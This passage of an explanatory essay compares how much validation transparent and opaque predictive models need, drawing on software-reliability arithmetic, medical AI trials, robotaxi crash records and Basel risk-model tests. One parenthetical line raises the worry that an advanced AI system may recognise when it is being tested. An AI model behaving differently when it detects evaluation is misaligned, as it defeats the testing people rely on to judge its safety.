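The formula leaves out what the validator believed before testing. The 95% means that a model with a failure rate of 0.001 or more would probably have been caught, not that this model has a 95% probability of being good enough. To get that probability, the validator has to start with a prior, a probability assigned before the tests, and update it. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) gives a general rule in which confidence that the failure rate is within the limit equals the probability that it is within the limit and all n tests are clean, divided by the overall probability of n clean tests.

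Let q be the validator's prior probability that the model is free of the fault. A fault-free model passes every test. The validator also needs a view on how often a faulty model would fail, and the answer depends heavily on that view.

Suppose first that a faulty model's failure rate could be anything between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Averaged over those rates, a faulty model passes n tests with probability 1/(n + 1). The part of this that comes from rates above 0.001 is 0.999ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1). The probability that the model is still over the limit after n clean tests is therefore

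(1 − q) × 0.999ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) ÷ [q + (1 − q)/(n + 1)]

and the bank wants this to be 5% or less. With q = 0 it simplifies to 0.999ⁿ⁺¹, and the bank needs 2,994 clean tests, almost the same as before. With q = 0.5 it simplifies to 0.999ⁿ⁺¹/(n + 2). After 17 tests this is 5.2%, and after 18 it is 4.9%, so 18 tests are enough.

On these assumptions, a validator who looks at a model and thinks it has a 50% chance of being free of the fault saves the bank 2,976 tests. That saving is implausibly large because it rests on the assumption that all failure rates are equally likely. If they were, half of all faulty models would fail more than half the time and only one in 100 would fail less than 1% of the time, so a handful of tests would expose nearly all of them. But a developer would have noticed a model that fails on half of applications long before it reached a validator, and the faults that survive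 development are likely to cause failures less often.

Now suppose instead that a faulty model fails only just more often than the limit of 0.001. This is the worst case, because a fault that breaks the limit by the smallest margin has the best chance of escaping the tests. The probability that the model is faulty after n clean tests is

(1 − q) × 0.999ⁿ ÷ [q + (1 − q) × 0.999ⁿ]

which is 5% or less when 0.999ⁿ is no greater than q/(19(1 − q)). For q = 0.5 that means 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.0526, which takes 2,943 tests. For q = 0.9 it means 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.474, which takes 747. At q = 0.95 the bank needs no tests, because the validator was already 95% sure.

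The table adds two cases in between, in which a faulty model fails once in 100 applications or once in ten.

| How often a faulty model fails | Clean tests needed, q = 0.5 | Clean tests needed, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | 2,943 | 747 |
| 1 in 100 | 293 | 75 |
| 1 in 10 | 28 | 8 |
| Any rate from 0 to 1, equally likely | 18 | 2 |

A favourable but uncertain opinion therefore does very little to reduce the testing needed for rare faults. A validator who studies a chart of the ensemble's average behaviour and concludes that it is probably fine, at q = 0.5, saves the bank 52 of 2,995 tests. Inspection saves a lot of testing only if it leaves the validator nearly certain, or if it rules out the rare faults, so that tests would soon reveal any fault that remains.

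Reading the scorecard's weight on missed payments does both, since a positive weight excludes this fault at any frequency. A logistic regression on 400 overlapping variables is much less clear. If several of its variables reflect missed payments and their weights have different signs, the reviewer has to work out which of them change together, and may end up no more certain than someone looking at a chart of the ensemble. Experiments are needed to find out how often reviewers notice a bad weight in practice, but the arithmetic shows how reliable they would have to be before their reading could replace much testing.

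Safety assessors who distrust their own guesses about failure rates can use conservative Bayesian inference. They state only the beliefs they can defend, such as a 50% chance that the software has no faults, and the calculation uses the prior that fits those beliefs but supports the claim least. If q is the only belief the assessor can defend, the method gives the top row of the table.

### Faults too rare to find by testing

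Software engineers had this debate decades before machine learning in banks became a concern. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers systems, such as flight controls, whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission may have to be no more than one in a billion. Such a system would fail once every 10 billion hours on average, so engineers would wait about 1.1 million years to see a failure if they tested one copy, and 114 years if they tested 10,000. Engineers also can't learn much about the true rate from a single failure. To keep the risk of rejecting a good system to 5%, and the risk of accepting one ten times worse to 1%, they would have to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies.

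Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this. One was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Using data from an earlier experiment on six programs, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs from one of them, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. Another was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine the outputs by voting. This works well if the versions fail independently, but when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

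Faster testing helps when a system receives inputs rarely and each test is quick. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could show that it meets the one-in-a-billion target in about 1.3 years. They thought few real-time systems would meet these conditions. A loan model comes closer to meeting them than a flight computer does, but only if the bank can recognise a failure immediately instead of waiting two years to see who defaults.

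Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined the available kinds of evidence, including testing, redundancy and good engineering practice, and concluded that each has limits as requirements become stricter. Combining them supported stronger claims, but these were often still several orders of magnitude short of what some applications needed. Other writers have credited them with a fixed limit of about one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They deny this in their 2011 article, arguing that what engineers can show depends on the system and the available evidence.

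All this work concerned conventional software, whose code engineers could read. Reading it could not replace billions of hours of testing, because 100,000 lines of code can easily contain a fault that nobody notices. The argument from opacity is therefore weakest for very rare and very serious failures in complex systems. The readable system may also need an impossible amount of testing, in which case requiring even more for the opaque one makes no practical difference. For the life-critical systems they studied, Butler and Finelli saw only two options: accept a less demanding reliability requirement, or give up on demonstrating reliability by experiment. They found neither "very appealing".

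### When a simple system might be perfect

If a system is simple enough, inspection can sometimes achieve what testing can't. Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, suggest that a system this simple might plausibly have no design faults, and show how to use that possibility in a reliability calculation.

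If both systems were complex, engineers could not multiply their failure rates, because some situations are harder to handle than others, and when one system fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore use the complex system's probability of failing on a given demand, pA, but for the simple system they use the probability that it is imperfect, pB, meaning that it has any fault that could ever cause a critical failure. They make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect simple system fails whenever the complex one does. The reactor then goes unprotected only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect. Imperfection is a permanent property of the design, so if pA and pB are known, knowing whether the simple system is imperfect doesn't change the probability that the complex one fails on a given demand. The probability that the reactor goes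 unprotected on that demand is therefore at most pA × pB.

With a pA of 0.001 and a pB of 0.01, that limit is one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby would add an allowance for mistakes that affect both systems, such as a misunderstood safety requirement. They suggest another one in 100,000, which brings the total to two in 100,000. To show by testing alone that a single system meets this limit, at 95% confidence, engineers would need about 150,000 tests without a failure.

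Evidence for a low pB comes from tests and from close analysis of the design, including mathematical proof. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini say that good development practice in general is also evidence that software might have no faults, but that it does not support a claim that the software fails at some particular low rate. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection*, see a further use for such evidence in systems that must never fail during their service life. Suppose the scorecard and the ensemble will each score a million applicants. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases would produce about 1,000 bad scores, while one with a 99% chance of being fault-free would have a 99% chance of producing none.

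This is probably the best reason for giving a transparent model credit that tests cannot easily provide. But it applies only to simple models, and only to faults that a reader can exclude completely. Some opaque models deserve the same credit. If a developer constrains the ensemble so that predicted risk never falls as missed payments rise, the ensemble cannot have that fault either, even though nobody has traced its 8,000 leaf values. The validator needs proof that the model has the property, and reading the whole rule is only one way to get it.

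The reactor example also applies only partly to lending. A reactor that shuts down unnecessarily is expensive but safe, so it makes sense to let either system stop it. A bank has no equivalent safe state, because refusing an applicant who would have repaid also does harm.

### Models that can memorise their training data

Statisticians at the FDA's device centre give a different reason for wanting more evidence. In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*, Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023) write that validating an opaque model typically involves larger and more representative datasets than validating an interpretable one. This is partly because models such as deep neural networks can memorise a small training set completely, even when its labels are random. A network could memorise which of 500 patients had cancer without learning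 anything that would help it diagnose new patients.

Memorisation is a real danger, but it comes from a model's flexibility rather than its opacity. A decision tree with a leaf for every patient can memorise a training set even though a reviewer can read each of its branches, while a vendor's secret 12-variable scorecard is opaque and can memorise hardly anything. If memorisation is the reason for asking for more data, the rule should apply to flexible models, whether or not anyone can read them.

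Memorisation by itself does not make a larger test set necessary either. A network that has only memorised its patients will do no better than chance on new ones, and testing it on a few hundred new patients would reveal this as clearly as it would for a logistic regression. The statisticians' case is stronger on representativeness. They warn that developers often use test data too similar to the training data, for instance by splitting one hospital's database at random. If every diseased patient in that database was scanned on the same machine, and the machine prints a label on its images, a flexible model can learn to recognise the label. It will then do just as well on the held-out half, which has the same labels. Chen and colleagues recommend testing on patients from other places and health systems. A model that uses only age and blood pressure could not make this mistake, so testing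 on outside data matters more for the flexible model.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain why models with equal test scores can behave differently elsewhere. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. With the same training data, arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the model's starting values, determine which of these models the developer gets.

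To look for this, they trained the same system repeatedly, changing only such details, and compared the results on ordinary held-out data and on "stress tests" with deliberately different data. In one experiment they trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50. On ordinary photographs the copies had almost identical accuracy, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones.

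They found similar patterns in systems meant for hospitals. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the fifth. They also tested copies of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from health records. When they shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, performance fell by different amounts in different copies. In two copies that differed only in their random starting values, most of the decisions that changed in one were for different patients or times than those that changed in the other.

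The language experiments tested 100 versions of a model built on BERT, an early language model. The versions matched human ratings of sentence similarity about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But they differed widely in how closely their associations between gender and occupation followed US employment statistics, with correlations from about 0.3 to 0.7. The experiments also reproduced earlier findings by other groups that language models with nearly equal test scores can differ in how much they rely on superficial shortcuts.

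More testing therefore has to mean different kinds of tests. If the bank doubles its held-out sample of ordinary loans, it gets a more precise AUC but learns nothing new about how the ensemble would behave in a recession. Likewise, the 2,995 clean tests only support a claim about applications like those the bank sampled. The bank needs more than one kind of stress test, since D'Amour and colleagues found that results on one were usually a poor guide to results on another. It also has to repeat the tests whenever it retrains the ensemble, because the new version may behave differently even if its AUC hasn't changed.

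But underspecification also occurs in transparent models. D'Amour and colleagues found it in a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, case numbers determine only the growth rate, β − 1/D. If cases grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, a β of 1.2 with a D of 1 fits the data as well as a β of 0.25 with a D of 20. The outbreak peaks with about 1.5% of the population infected at once under the first pair of values, and about 48% under the second. The early data can't determine which forecast is right, even though anyone can read the whole model.

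Reading it does help someone who knows the disease. An epidemiologist who has seen patients stay infectious for about a week would reject both values of D, and modellers use outside data of this kind to narrow the possibilities. The weights of an opaque network usually have no such meaning, so nobody can compare them with what doctors or bankers already know.

That advantage disappears when the reader has no outside knowledge to apply. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a linear score that predicts pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Because neighbouring genetic variants tend to be inherited together, each version could use different variants and still do about equally well on British participants in UK Biobank, a large health database. The versions' accuracy varied far more on the database's non-British participants, and was only weakly related to their accuracy on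 the British ones (a rank correlation of 0.135). A reviewer could read every weight in all 1,000 versions and still not know which variants affect eye pressure and which are merely inherited with those that do.

### A readable formula can rest on bad data

The argument for extra testing depends on validators knowing more about a transparent model than about an opaque one. They do know the transparent model's rule, but they may know no more about the data behind it or how well it works in a new place.

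The sepsis model sold by Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records in the United States, is a useful case because it used an old-fashioned method, penalised logistic regression, which is related to the bank's scorecard. Epic developed it on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. At the alert threshold they examined, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Part of the gap in AUC may reflect differences in how Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis and timed its onset.

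Epic kept the formula proprietary, so the model was opaque to the hospitals that used it, and the case doesn't rule out that disclosure would have made a difference. A doctor reading the list of inputs might have objected to some of them. But even with a published formula, people in Michigan could have learned that the AUC there was 0.63 only by running the model on their own patients.

Cohen and colleagues argue that traditional "handcrafted" models in finance are more robust to errors and biases in data, and that it is easier to tell when they are inadequate. That is plausible for a pricing formula derived from economic theory, because the theory fixes most of its form. The bank's scorecard lacks that protection, because a training procedure chose its weights from the same past loans used to train the ensemble. If the bank's records wrongly mark some repaid loans as defaults, the error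 will distort both models. A reviewer might see nothing wrong with a scorecard weight of 0.7 that should have been 0.5. The bank would have to check the scorecard's data as thoroughly as the ensemble's to catch such errors.

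## What a record of good performance can establish

Some people argue that if the ensemble predicts defaults as well as the scorecard in good enough tests, the bank has learned what it needed to know and loses little by being unable to read the ensemble's rule. Their best examples come from medicine, where doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

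Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. They have used lithium as a mood stabiliser since the mid-twentieth century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) uses the example of acetaminophen (paracetamol), which doctors know is safe and effective from many randomised trials, although researchers disagree about how it works. The paper argues that hospitals should judge AI in the same way, by rigorous validation on the developer's data and on outside data, and cautions against requiring explainability.

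A 2019 version of the argument starts from the gaps in medical knowledge. If doctors understand a disease poorly, a plausible account of why a treatment should work is weak evidence that it does. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles and nearby lymph nodes, on the theory that taking more tissue would make recurrence less likely. Randomised trials eventually showed that women lived as long after smaller operations. On this view, a hospital that rejects an accurate opaque system for a less accurate one it can explain accepts more missed diagnoses for the sake of an explanation, a kind of evidence that has often misled doctors.

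The argument assumes that trials measure what patients care about, that the results will hold for later patients, and that an explanation adds little to those results. It also assumes that software resembles a drug in the ways that matter, and critics focus most on this assumption.

Nobody can fully explain how lithium works, but doctors know a good deal about it. The kidneys clear it from the body, so dehydration or certain blood-pressure drugs can raise it to a toxic level, which doctors watch for with blood tests. Doctors can therefore anticipate problems in patients whom the original trials may have left out. No comparable science predicts which patients an image classifier will misjudge. This is a good objection to relying on a trial alone, but it doesn't show that a validator must be able to read the system's whole decision rule. Doctors use lithium safely with partial knowledge, and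 a hospital can have partial knowledge of an opaque system too, such as which scanners produced its training images.

Another objection is that a lithium tablet contains the same dose wherever a patient takes it. Software is, if anything, more uniform, because every hospital can run an identical copy, but its inputs differ. Two hospitals may record the same illness under different codes or take the same image on different machines. Patients' bodies also differ, and drug trials deal with that by enrolling many kinds of patient. Ghassemi and colleagues, quoted by the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo in *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), likewise ask for AI to be validated "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible".

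A drug trial supports only a narrow claim, that a certain dose helps people with a certain illness. An AI system's record is similarly limited, because its performance can vary widely across tasks that look alike. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a field experiment in which AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to get one complex task right. People who compare AI systems to medicines can accept this limit and restrict each system to the tasks it has been tested on.

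Drug regulation is also a precedent for treating opaque and transparent systems alike. A US drug company doesn't have to run a larger trial because it can't explain how its drug works. The label just states that the mechanism is unknown. But all new drugs face a demanding standard. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) notes that approvals typically rest on large randomised trials with the main measure of success fixed in advance. Regulators can accept an unknown mechanism because they require so much evidence of the effect. The analogy therefore best supports equal treatment when opaque and transparent systems must both meet a standard about that strong.

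### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend computational reliabilism, the view that people can be justified in believing a computer's result without knowing how the computer reached it, if the process that produced it is reliable. Similarly, a nurse can trust a thermometer without knowing how its sensor works if the thermometer has repeatedly matched a reference instrument.

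Durán and Formanek developed their theory for computer simulations. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends it to algorithms in general and describes it as externalist, meaning that justification comes from facts outside the algorithm, not from displaying its functions and variables. The signs of reliability he accepts come from formal methods, performance metrics, expert competence and the research culture in which the system was built.

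That list covers much more than a test score. A bank that followed it would still ask who built the ensemble, how they cleaned the loan records and whether they used established methods. Those questions make up a large part of any review of conceptual soundness. The theory supports approving a model without a readable rule, but gives little support for approving one on its AUC alone.

Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the theory to medicine in 2021. According to *Transparent AI* (2021), a reply in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, they consider current transparency methods necessary but not sufficient to establish that a system is trustworthy. One such method is an interpretable predictor, a simpler model that stands in for the opaque one. The simpler model can't make the original fully transparent, so a hospital still needs other grounds for trusting the original's results.

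An average counts all mistakes alike, which is one difficulty for reliabilists. Suppose the ensemble is right about almost everyone but gives an absurdly high risk to the few applicants whose credit files the bureau has merged with a stranger's. Its AUC would barely change. A reliabilist can reply that the bank should count serious errors separately and set a limit for them. That seems right, but serious errors are usually rare, so the bank will need a much longer record to show that the ensemble meets the limit.

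An average success rate also depends on which cases went into it. Mayo considers the common question of whether a patient would choose a machine that succeeds in 90% of operations or a surgeon who succeeds in 80%. She replies that the answer depends partly on where the rates come from, because the surgeon may be getting the hardest cases. Assigning cases at random removes this problem.

### A randomised trial in breast screening

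The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial produced one of the strongest performance records of any opaque medical system. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported or standard screening. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reported the final results.

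In the standard screening group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. Transpara is a convolutional neural network, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Such networks learn their own visual features from examples, and a radiologist cannot follow the calculation from pixels to score.

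| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with 44% fewer readings. Recalls rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

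Software that helps find more cancers could still cause radiologists to miss dangerous ones, so the main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round. The rates in the table correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Counting these as missed gives the sensitivity figures, since screening found 338 of 420 cancers (80.5%) with AI and 262 of 355 (73.8%) without.

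Before the trial, the researchers decided to count AI support as no worse if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in the interval cancer rate. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met that standard. AusDoc's headline, that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%", overstates the evidence, because even with more than 100,000 women the trial could not establish that the rate fell.

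Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion* that none of the trial's three published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Of the 76 extra cancers found with AI, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. Some in situ cancers never become dangerous, and nobody can yet tell for certain which of these women benefited from treatment.

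MASAI rightly tested radiologists and software working together. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, scored 76% on written cases, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself. A hospital that looked only at the model's score would have expected a much larger benefit from giving doctors access to it.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports similar gains in two other countries. Detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screens with AI, and in a German study of 463,094 women it was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study assigned women at random, so they are weaker evidence that AI caused the gains, but they make it less likely that the Swedish result depended on something specific to its four sites.

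A hospital has good reason to adopt the software for this use without understanding how it works. At least one radiologist still reads every scan, and the hospital knows how the arrangement compares with its usual practice. A hospital that wanted to stop using radiologists to read scans would need another trial.

### What most medical devices have instead

Few AI devices have evidence of this quality. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) read the public documents on 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 62 of these documents, or 9.0%, contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance, meaning one that follows new cases once the device is on sale. People who argue for better monitoring often cite this figure, which comes from the preprint *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, later published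 in *npj Digital Medicine* as *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*.

The figure is easy to misreport because it describes only what public documents contain. A company could run such a study without being counted among the 62. Konrad and colleagues cite the figure accurately at first but later write that nine percent of devices "include a prospective surveillance plan", which is a different claim. The preprint is also inconsistent in places, giving the share of documents with data on race or ethnicity as 3.6% in one passage and 14.5% in another.

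About 70% of the documents contained a performance study from before authorisation, but 63% gave no sample size, and only 32% gave any information about the machine-learning technique. The missing information about technique is a problem for anyone who wants stricter rules for opaque devices, because the public record doesn't show which devices are opaque, let alone whether they perform worse.

Abulibdeh and colleagues counted 1,357 devices with FDA clearance or approval by December 2025. They linked only 34 of them to registered trials, and only three to trials whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or ability to function. Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The trial counts may be too low, since the researchers found trials mainly through links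 in FDA summaries. That method can miss trials that independent researchers run after a device is on sale, such as MASAI.

The FDA also collects reports of malfunctions and injuries, and some of its monitoring is not public. But *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, a study of the agency's adverse-event database, found that much of the information was missing, inaccurate or vague. The reports also omitted the data developers used to train and validate their models, where the largest risks lie, according to the study.

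Some evidence links testing before sale to fewer problems afterwards. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. The recall rate was 2.6% among devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% among those without one. Other differences between the devices probably account for part of the gap. Devices that combined software with hardware had far more recalls than standalone software, and the association with clinical studies was weaker and quite uncertain after the researchers adjusted for such differences. Recalls were most often linked to problems with how people used the devices, which reading the model's rule would probably not have revealed.

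So the case for judging systems by performance is much stronger for the system tested in MASAI than for the typical device. A regulator that drops the demand for explanations and then accepts a small study on old images follows the medicines argument in waiving explanations but ignores its requirement for rigorous testing. *Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) proposes making validation a central part of regulation, together with independent audits and checks after deployment. It also warns against using validation to excuse opacity where an explanation would be affordable and useful.

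### Driving records and rare harms

Breast cancer is common enough for a large trial to count cases, but fatal road crashes are much rarer per mile driven. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove their safety. The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the same arithmetic as for clean software tests, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for the injury rate.

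When Kalra and Paddock wrote, companies had only small test fleets, but robotaxi services have since accumulated miles much faster. In *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported on 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel by the end of January that year. Crashes that injured anyone, crashes that set off an airbag and crashes that caused a suspected serious injury were each significantly less frequent than for human drivers. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, with a confidence interval from 87% to 99%.

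These percentages depend on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Waymo's researchers matched the human crash rates to the places, road types and vehicle types in its service. A national average would have been misleading, because it includes rural highways where the robotaxis did not operate. The human group still includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and old cars without automatic braking. The comparison is fair for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace typical traffic, but sober drivers in new cars would have a lower crash rate than this group.

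Crashes are also counted differently for automated cars and human drivers. Konrad and colleagues note that US regulators require companies to report specified crashes involving automated cars. Human crash rates come largely from police records, which omit many minor collisions. This difference matters less for crashes that cause serious injuries, because those rarely go unreported.

Even this record was too short to establish much about deaths. At the national rate from 2016, human drivers would have been involved in about 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have had a 54% chance of driving that far without a death. Waymo has driven much further since, but it could gather this evidence only by putting its cars on public roads while the evidence about deaths was still limited. The injury evidence was useful in the meantime because a fleet that rarely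 injures anyone is unlikely to kill often, though this assumes that the two rates are linked.

### The Basel traffic-light test

Banks face a similar problem with short records. Each day, a bank that trades shares and bonds estimates its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of days. A day when the loss exceeds the estimate is called an exception. In 1996 the Basel Committee introduced a test that counts exceptions over 250 trading days, roughly a year, and sorts models into three zones. Up to four exceptions put a model in the green zone, where the bank faces no penalty. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the bank's capital requirement generally rises with each further exception. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where supervisors presume that the model is faulty.

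An accurate model should have 2.5 exceptions a year on average. Now suppose a bank's model is too optimistic, and losses exceed its estimate on 2% of days instead of 1%. It covers 98% of days when it should cover 99%, so it should have five exceptions on average. If the days are independent, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

where p is the true daily probability of an exception and C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up the probabilities gives the chance that each model lands in each zone.

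| Zone | Exceptions | True coverage 99% | True coverage 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | under 0.1% | 3.0% |

The faulty model has exceptions twice as often as it should, yet it has a 44% chance of a clean result. The accurate model has an 11% chance of landing in the yellow zone by chance. If the committee lowered the limit to catch more faulty models, it would also penalise accurate models more often.

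A longer record better separates the accurate model from the faulty one. With a limit of 14 exceptions over 1,000 trading days, the accurate model would pass 92% of the time and the faulty one only 10% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is about four years, and by then the bank may hold different assets in a different market. The calculation also assumes that exceptions are independent. In practice they cluster in crises, so a model can go through a calm year without trouble and then have ten exceptions in a month.

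The test doesn't use the model's formula, so a transparent model with true coverage of 98% passes just as often as an opaque one. But when a model falls in the yellow zone, the Basel Committee expects supervisors to consider whether the cause was bad data, a flaw in the model or bad luck. This is easier to settle with a transparent model, because supervisors can trace how it arrived at its estimates on the days in question.

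### When a record carries over to future use

A good record is evidence about past cases. A validator who relies on it for future ones needs the inputs to stay similar, the outcomes to be observable, the record to contain enough cases from each important group, and the system to remain the same. These conditions apply to transparent systems too. (For advanced AI there is the further worry that a system may recognise when someone is testing it.)

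A record of good performance loses value when the inputs change. Epic's sepsis model, for example, performed much worse in Michigan than its developer had reported. A hospital can detect such a change without waiting for bad outcomes by comparing this month's inputs with those from the validation study. It can then investigate any difference, such as brighter images from a new mammography machine. It is harder to know which changes matter. If a formula uses only age and blood pressure, a reviewer can tell that brighter images won't affect it. With an opaque image classifier, the hospital has to test the new images or treat any noticeable change as a possible problem.

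Outcomes can be observed in breast screening because most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms, but a bank's record of defaults covers only the people it lent to. If the ensemble wrongly rejects most applicants who have recently moved from abroad, that record could look excellent for years. To find the error, the bank would have to accept some losses by lending to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse.

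A long record may also include too few cases from some groups. Suppose the bank lends to 1,000 people whom the ensemble puts at 10% risk, and 50 of them are seasonal workers whose true risk is 20%. About 105 borrowers would default instead of the predicted 100, a difference well within ordinary variation. The bank could check the seasonal workers separately and investigate if ten or more default. A group whose true risk was 10% would trigger that check only about 2% of the time, but a group whose true risk was 20% would fail to trigger it 44% of the time. With 500 seasonal workers, about 100 would default where the ensemble predicted 50, and the bank would almost certainly notice the problem.

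A system's record may no longer apply after an update. MASAI tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and its final results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined the trial. A hospital that buys a later version could run it on stored mammograms from the trial and compare its scores with the known outcomes. This would be far quicker than another trial and would reveal whether the new version was worse at spotting the same cancers. Robotaxi companies also revise their software regularly, so a total of 56.7 million miles combines the records of several versions.

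Stored images can't show whether the radiologists have changed. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who had begun to use AI routinely during colonoscopies, or bowel examinations, to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. Something else may have caused the fall, since the study only compared results before and after. If the AI did cause it, a clinic with an excellent first-year record could be worse at catching what the software misses by its third year, even if the software hasn't changed.

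## Whether transparency helps people find errors

A system can have a long, excellent record and still contain a serious fault if every case used to test it shares the conditions that caused the fault. People who want stricter validation for opaque models assume that someone reading a transparent model would notice such a fault. Readers have done so, and the best-known example comes from pneumonia care.

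### The pneumonia model that got asthma backwards

In the mid-1990s, a large research project used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the team still decided not to use the neural networks on patients.

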